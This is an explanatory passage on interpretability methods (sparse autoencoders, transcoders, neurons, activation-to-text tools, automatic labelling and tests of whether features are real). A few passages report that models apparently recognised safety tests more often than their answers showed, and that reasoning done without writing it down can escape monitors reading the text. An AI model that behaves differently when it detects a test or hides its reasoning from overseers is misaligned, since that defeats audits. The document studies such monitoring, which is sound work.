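$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

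ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the offsets $b$ are learned, and $d_i$ is the dictionary's $i$th direction.

The tiny network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions shows why the encoder needs an offset. Neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so an input that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, also has a dot product of 0.309 with each neighbour. Let the encoder compute

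$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.447\, d_i^{\top}x - 0.447)$$

The first entry is then 1. The two neighbours get 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero. So the encoder recovers one feature out of five from only two numbers. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the correct two entries are active, but both equal 1.45 instead of 1. The method relies on features being rare enough that this seldom happens.

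Nothing so far makes the strengths sparse. The original way to do this was to add an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of all the entries:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The dictionary directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. If an input contains a single feature of strength $a$, and $f$ is its estimated strength, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets an estimate of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less gets an estimate of 0.

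A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. In the basic version, $k$ is the same for every input, although complex inputs presumably need more features than simple ones.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with eight entries for each of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 33,000 in all. With more entries, an SAE can rebuild activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but it may split a broad feature into several narrow ones. A small dictionary might have one entry for cars, while a large one might have separate entries for sports cars, taxis and car parks. An auditor who mistook the taxi entry for the model's whole representation of cars would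 miss most cars.

Stronger pressure for sparsity leaves fewer entries to interpret on each input, and usually a larger residual. It can also change what an entry means. Suppose "animal" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). A dog is also an animal, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs both entries for a dog, at a total strength of 2. If the second direction is instead $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, one entry of strength 1.41 is enough, and the L1 penalty is lower. The first entry is then inactive for dogs but still active for other animals, an effect researchers call absorption. Someone looking at the inputs that activate the first entry would see cats, horses and fish, and might well label it "animal" without noticing that dogs were missing.

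An SAE leaves a residual, $x-\hat x$, just as a list of named axes does. The loss measures the residual by its length, so the SAE can still miss a short but influential part of the activation. Rebuilding the activations well also doesn't show that the trained dictionary contains the network's own features.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It reads the activation that enters a layer of neurons and tries to predict what the layer will add to the network's running sum:

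$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Here MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the block of neurons, and $\hat y$ is the sum of the active dictionary entries. An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Researchers can replace the original block with the transcoder to trace how features in one layer affect features in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and can write to all the later ones. But a trace made with a replacement partly describes the replacement, and the difference between the replacement and the real block remains unexplained.

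### The network's own neurons

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the original computation. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^{\top}x)\,(u^{\top}x)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero, so the first reading acts as a gate. The neuron adds $h\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. When the gate is open, the neuron pushes along $w$ if the second reading is positive and against $w$ if it is negative. Cammarata counts these two cases separately and calls them the neuron's poles.

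Arora and colleagues tested whether one can explain a behaviour with as few neurons as SAE features. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activation of every other unit with its average. If $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference between the model's raw scores, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

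$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit has been averaged. A score of 1 means that the selected units produce the full preference. They also removed the circuit and left everything else running, in which case a good circuit should leave a score near 0.

About 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which made the neuron circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the 4,096 coordinates of the block's output, after the contributions of 14,336 neurons had been added together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before that addition, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating each unit's effect.

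In a second experiment, they asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

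Both experiments support using neurons as units of explanation, but finding a sparse circuit doesn't mean understanding it. The 23 neurons were chosen for their readable descriptions, and the method identified 234 others as important too. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. An account based on neurons also leaves out attention, which moves information between positions in the text and adds its own vectors to the residual stream.

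Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. An auditor who concentrated on the strong activations would have much less to examine. But the 2.9% is an average over text, and a weak activation that matters in one conversation in a million would hardly affect it. Such rare cases matter because, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the field set out to explain and anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations.

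### Does a neuron have one meaning?

The best-known example of a neuron with mixed meanings comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the example famous, now argues that the two share a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

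Unlike "cats or cars", the V-shape explanation covers pool tables and trains as well as the original pair, and it fits the response to round shapes. This makes it better than an arbitrary similarity, which could be found between any two things.

Cammarata claims more broadly that neurons develop by generalising from one case to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Retrained versions of the image classifier behaved similarly at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. An SAE splits features in a similar way when its dictionary is enlarged, but here the network itself makes the division.

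Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a "Trump" neuron also responds weakly to MAGA hats, which could count as the same job or a second one.

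The 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that a project started by Cammarata at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, according to the newsletter thezvi, because the earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has now examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. This figure is easier to compare with the 1.7% because the network is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both.

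Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes his view that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That figure and the 90% can both be right, because researchers could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

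Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this argument by asking what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. They report that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't conflict with a neuron having different roles in different contexts.

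To read a neuron's contribution, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a vector inside the network into a list of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and here it records how later activations respond to a small change in earlier ones. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy values. They got better readings by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Because both versions output a list of tokens, a contribution that matches no token will be hard to read with either.

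Neurons are useful even when their meanings are imperfect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. If an auditor already has a concept and some labelled examples, a probe is therefore probably still the better detector.

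### Turning activations into text

Neurons and SAEs leave the auditor with thousands of units to interpret. Some newer methods instead produce a sentence about the whole activation.

The December 2025 entry in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes Anthropic's activation oracles as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Researchers insert an activation where the representation of an ordinary token would go, then add a question in plain language. They train the model on questions with known answers and then ask it new ones. The oracle is a kind of probe when the auditor supplies the concept, as in "Does the model think that the user is lying?", but an open question such as "What is the model thinking about?" lets the oracle propose one.

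A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It has the same overall plan as an SAE, but the description in the middle is a text instead of a list of feature strengths. One model, $V$, writes a description of the activation, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert x - R(V(x))\big\rVert^2$$

so a description is good if it preserves the information in the activation.

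Anthropic used this method in safety tests of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, the descriptions suggested that the models recognised that they were being tested more often than their answers showed. This matters for an audit because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and an auditor could not tell this from its answers.

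However, the descriptions can be plausible but wrong. A language model that writes "a worried student is finishing an essay before a deadline" may have taken the student from the activation and made up the deadline, because students often have deadlines. The training objective does little to prevent this, since a false detail doesn't make the reconstruction worse if $R$ ignores it. One way to check is to delete the detail and rebuild the activation. If the result is just as close to the original, the detail wasn't carrying any information.

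Conversely, $V$ and $R$ could learn during training to use a word as a code for something else, much as a unit named "tumour grade" can carry information about whether a cancer has spread. $R$ would then rebuild the activation accurately from a text that misleads a human reader. Paraphrasing the description could test for this. The rebuilt activation should stay about the same if $R$ relies on the meaning, but may change a lot if $R$ relies on the exact words.

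An auditor can check a claim about the input, such as the presence of a student, against the text the model was reading. That text can't confirm a claim that the model believes it is being tested, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as results from a probe trained on known tests or from an intervention that weakens the supposed belief and changes the model's behaviour.

These methods have nonetheless become central to Anthropic's work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into components. It now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems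 this way, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Automatic labelling

An SAE entry or a neuron is identified only by a number. Because a layer has tens of thousands of them, researchers usually have a language model name them. For each one, the model receives passages that strongly activate it, with the activations marked, and proposes a description such as "references to US states". This step introduces human vocabulary, which the search for features did not use.

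Arora and colleagues took their labels from a system that wrote 20 descriptions for each neuron. A second language model, trained as a simulator, used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The system kept the description whose predictions best matched the real activations. That description may still be poor if none of the 20 contains the right idea.

Tigges and colleagues had research agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, and scored the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

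Random text makes this an easy test. A neuron that responds only to Colorado could pass with the label "US states", because most random passages don't mention any state. Passages about Utah and Nevada would expose the mistake. The accuracy also doesn't carry over directly to monitoring. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

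A more demanding test is whether a simulation based on the label can replace the neuron. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put simulated activations in its place. If $L$ is the prediction loss, one can write the share of the damage repaired as

$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where the ceiling is the best repair possible in that test. The simulations recovered 73%, counting only the range in which the neuron is strongly active. This score is more informative than detection because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output. The remaining 27% is information about the neuron that the description lacked or the simulator failed to use.

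In the third test, a model used the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. Some of these texts activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but the test can't show what else activates it.

Labels also tend to describe what activates a unit and omit what the unit adds. This is why the automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Cammarata gives a similar case, a "Titanic" neuron with activations that seemed unrelated. Many of them turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

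The choice of examples also affects the label. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that could turn out to be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. A label based on the strongest activations can be accurate for those and wrong for the rest. Rare uses are easy to miss even among strong activations. Tigges and colleagues describe a "Colorado" neuron that also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would probably score well in any test made up mostly of Colorado examples, but an auditor searching the labels for "tornado" would not find the neuron.

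## How can one test that a discovered feature is real?

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the network, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a direction learned by training the SAE to reduce a loss. A different direction might have reduced the loss just as much, so before testing the entry's label, an auditor needs evidence that the entry reflects the network and isn't an accident of the SAE's training run.

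### Many dictionaries fit equally well

Write the activations for many inputs as the rows of a matrix $A$, the feature strengths as the rows of $Z$ and the dictionary's directions as the rows of $D$. A perfect reconstruction means $A = ZD$. But for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$A = ZD = (ZR)(R^{-1}D)$$

so the strengths $ZR$ and the directions $R^{-1}D$ reconstruct the activations just as well. Suppose $D$ contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we rotate them by 45 degrees to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). An input that had only the first feature, at strength 1, now has both new features at strength 0.71. The reconstruction is identical, so its error gives no reason to prefer either dictionary.

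Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for generators that may be non-linear. They assumed that each example, such as an image, comes from at least two independent hidden factors $z$, such as shape and colour. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

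$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Changing any one of the old factors changes all the new ones. Yet a generator built on the new factors can produce exactly the same images, so a method that receives only the images can't determine which set of factors is right. The simplest case is two independent variables that follow the same bell curve around zero. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that curve.

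The problem also appeared in practice when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data and ignores any structure that real data may have. One can avoid its conclusion by supplying labels, or by making assumptions about both the method and the data. SAEs assume that features are sparse. In the rotated example, this assumption selects the original dictionary, because it describes the input with one active entry while the rotated dictionary needs two.

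*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition under which sparsity is enough. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one can build one of them from the others. If

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m$$

then no activation has two different descriptions with $m$ or fewer active entries. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

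The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows where this stops working. Any three arrows in a plane are dependent and no two of these five are, so the spark is 3. Descriptions with one active entry are therefore unique, but descriptions with two need not be. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are three neighbouring arrows, then

$$f_1 + f_2 = 2.618\,f_1 + 1.618\,f_3$$

and both sides have two active entries. A penalty on total strength would favour the left side, but that doesn't show that the network combined those two features.

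The spark condition also takes the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE has to learn it. A uniqueness result covers TopK SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly, but real SAEs leave a residual. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for a residual and prove that two training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths if the reconstruction error is low, entries that are active together point in sufficiently different directions, the entries occur in many combinations, and their strengths vary enough. Two features that always occur together would violate the condition on combinations.

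Nelson and colleagues then trained several copies of each SAE and compared which entries were active on the same input. They measured agreement as the number of entries active in both copies divided by the number active in at least one. On the simpler of two artificial datasets, a design with a more powerful encoder reached 0.997. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested but reached an agreement of only 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of an ordinary TopK SAE. The researchers suspect that training doesn't find the best solution. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't treat lower reconstruction error as a sign that the features are more trustworthy.

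### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, but researchers can make artificial activations from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active entries, neither of which anyone would know for a real network.

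When all features were equally common, three of the designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining roughly 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active entries leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

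In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The designs could explain this much variance while missing most features because the frequencies were so uneven. The most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences and the rarest half less than 1%, so an SAE can leave out the rarest half with almost no effect on its reconstruction. These rare features may matter most to an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour.

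The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered them best. They don't recommend TopK on this basis, because its advantage disappeared in their tests on a real language model.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if part of it never learns. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

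- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so training affects only when each entry is active.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and each may move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder has random weights, so training sets only the threshold at which each entry becomes active and the direction it adds.

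They trained all of them on 500 million tokens and scored them in four ways. The first score was the share of variance explained. The second, for labelling, came from a detection test of automatic descriptions. The third, for probing, was the accuracy of the single entry that best separated labelled examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews. The fourth was for editing. They copied some of the strengths for "Tokyo" into the description of "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still getting its other attributes right.

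The best baseline scored 0.87 on labelling, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These headline figures take whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the figures for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B make clear:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
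|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training helps, but much less than one would expect if these scores measured how well SAEs discover true features.

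The probing result arises because, with about 74,000 entries to choose from, a few will separate positive from negative reviews fairly well even if their directions are random. Much of the success comes from using the labels to choose the best entry. For editing, the researchers also train a mask to select which strengths to copy, and a good mask may make up for a poor dictionary.

These results don't show that the trained features are random, because the soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, can still learn a good deal. Its entries must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. An entry that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly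 calculate that a soft-frozen entry has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even then, an entry could reach a similarity of 0.31 with a true feature.

The high labelling score has a similar weakness as evidence against SAEs. A label describes when an entry is active, which depends on the encoder. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder could learn freely, so its entries may be well-trained detectors attached to nearly random directions. The SAE with the frozen encoder better tests whether random activation patterns can get good labels, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

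On the other hand, the directions of an ordinary SAE may not be very well trained either. In one that Korznikov and colleagues examined, most directions had moved little from their random start after 5% of training, although the share of variance explained had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They advise training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test. A large gap would be evidence of learning, but a labelling score of 0.90 is hard to interpret without the baseline score of 0.87.

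One can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs produce features even for transformers with random weights. An entry for "lion" may therefore describe the text accurately but have nothing to do with what the network learned. As with probes, an auditor who wants to attribute a feature to training should check that an untrained copy of the network doesn't also produce it.

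### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary entry reflects the network, a second SAE should also find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so that the overall similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

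In Pythia-160M, the two runs shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 entries. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of their 131,000 entries. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared entries are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. So a good label doesn't show that another run would find the feature, and the model may use features that a given run missed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its features should not be read as a complete list of those the model uses.

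Agreement between runs depends on the SAE's design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active entries lowered it, and longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries had found that runs shared more than 90% of their entries. Oddly, TopK did best with planted features but worse here, which is a reason not to choose a design based on one test.

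Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same kind of matching to test how much data an SAE needs. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the shares of entries with a close match in the reference were 2%, 17% and 29%. Reconstruction was already near the reference level at 25 million tokens, and several other standard scores hardly depended on the amount of data. Stopping training when those scores levelled off would therefore leave a dictionary in which most entries could still change.

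Loosening the criterion for a match would hide the problem. At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the entries had the same partner in both pairings, but many of these pairs had little in common. In one pair with moderate similarity, from another SAE design, one entry was active on words about cancer and medical research and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless, though. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a test with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time. They returned different directions for the 20, but those directions tended to lie in the same plane. The same thing might happen in a real network with the weekday circle, which lies roughly in a plane. Two dictionaries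 could use different axes to describe the same plane. An auditor who finds a group of unstable entries can therefore check whether their span, the set of all points one can build by combining them, is stable.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction loss, and notes that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be the stable ones, so seed tests are least reassuring for rare features. Stability also can't show that a feature is correct. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, including the one halfway between two true features in the earlier example.

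### Features that split and come back

An entry can be stable and still be inactive on some examples that fit its label. One reason is absorption, as with the "animal" entry that was inactive for dogs. Testing for this requires a concept with an exact definition, such as a word's first letter. One can then measure how often the entry is active for each kind of example, since a good average can hide a subgroup on which the entry is never active.

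Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report such figures for SAEs of different sizes. They looked for the entry that best detected the prefix "a" and measured how often it was active on inputs with four longer prefixes:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

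In the middle dictionary, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the words with those beginnings. The general entry returned in the largest dictionary, alongside the specific ones. An auditor with only the middle dictionary might have concluded that the model has no feature for words that start with "a".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain the pattern with pets. If a dictionary has room for only one entry for pets, the best choice is a direction for pets in general. With room for two, entries for "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" are more efficient because each animal then needs only one active entry, but no single entry is active for all pets. With room for three, the dictionary can have separate entries for "pet", "dog" and "cat". They call the mixed directions molecules and the separate ones atoms.

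The largest dictionary uses two active entries to represent a dog, so dictionary size is not the only factor. When the researchers allowed more active entries in the smaller dictionaries, the dip for the prefix "a" disappeared. More data may not have the same effect. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not systematically reduce absorption, and that SAEs trained on less data often did better than their reference.

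Allowing more active entries can also make rare features less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, common features nearly always did. For rare features, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, the average chance of staying active fell from 65% to 50% as the number of entries allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so the usual score again got better while rare features became less reliable.

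Entries seem to drop out after a paraphrase because of the top-$k$ cutoff. With a large $k$, many entries have scores close to the cutoff, and a small change of wording can reorder them. Among active entries closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. An auditor can therefore use an entry's distance from the cutoff as a warning sign. Features that depend on the exact wording should drop out when it changes. But if an auditor relies on a feature labelled "threat" and it disappears when the threat is rephrased, either the label or the feature is wrong.

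### Does the model use the feature?

A feature could pass all of these tests without affecting what the model does, and a good label is only weak evidence that it has an effect. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how well language models could label each SAE's features with how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time. When the researchers kept only the features with the largest effect on the next token, the correlation disappeared.

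The direct test is to remove the feature and see what changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for the same feature in many contexts. They first replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, then removed the feature from that reconstruction, so that the SAE's own error would not count as an effect of the feature. For each context, they recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed.

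Few features pushed these scores in the same direction every time. Features involved in recalling facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects that shared some structure, but usually along several directions. Features involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt had mostly scattered effects. This makes sense, because a feature that helps the model copy a word should favour a different word in each context. A variable effect is therefore a good reason not to steer with a feature, but not to dismiss it. To test a copying feature, one should check whether removing it makes the model worse at copying, rather than whether it always promotes the same token.

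### The case for atomic features

The results so far fit the view that SAE features are convenient rather than true. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg disagree, and propose a theory in which true features exist and SAEs find some of them. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a network has $M$ atomic features and each activation is a weighted sum of at most $K$ of them. It also requires any $2K$ of the feature directions to be different enough that the activation determines how strongly each feature is present.

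If the features also occur in all combinations and with varied strengths, no other dictionary with the same size and sparsity can describe every activation exactly. None can do it with fewer than $K$ active entries, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries would need at least $2K$ active ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved these results, and a computer has checked the proofs. The rotated dictionary at the start of this section fits the theorem, since it needed twice as many active entries for the same input.

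A real SAE is probably far too small to hold all the atoms, and it only approximates the activations. The main result, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. An SAE with $m$ entries and a loss close to the best possible will recover every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

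where $C$ is a constant. The sum is how often, in total, the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary occur. So larger dictionaries should recover the same common atoms as smaller ones and then add rarer ones. The result requires the right sparsity, and each atom must sometimes occur without any given other one.

In one of their examples, you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day and have a very small vocabulary. You could save a word by inventing one for "sidewalk tree". But to describe a tree by itself, you would need a second word for the absence of a sidewalk, so you would save nothing over having "tree" and "sidewalk".

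This would explain why SAEs differ so much yet have something in common. It also makes three falsifiable predictions. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different data should share features, and a large enough dictionary should contain both general features and their special cases. The researchers tested these predictions on two models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries.

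About 73% of the directions in one model's 4,096-entry dictionary, and 69% in the other's, had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum 15%, so similarity between the collections can't explain most of the overlap between dictionaries. The test of the third prediction used letter prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of these hierarchies, average recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries.

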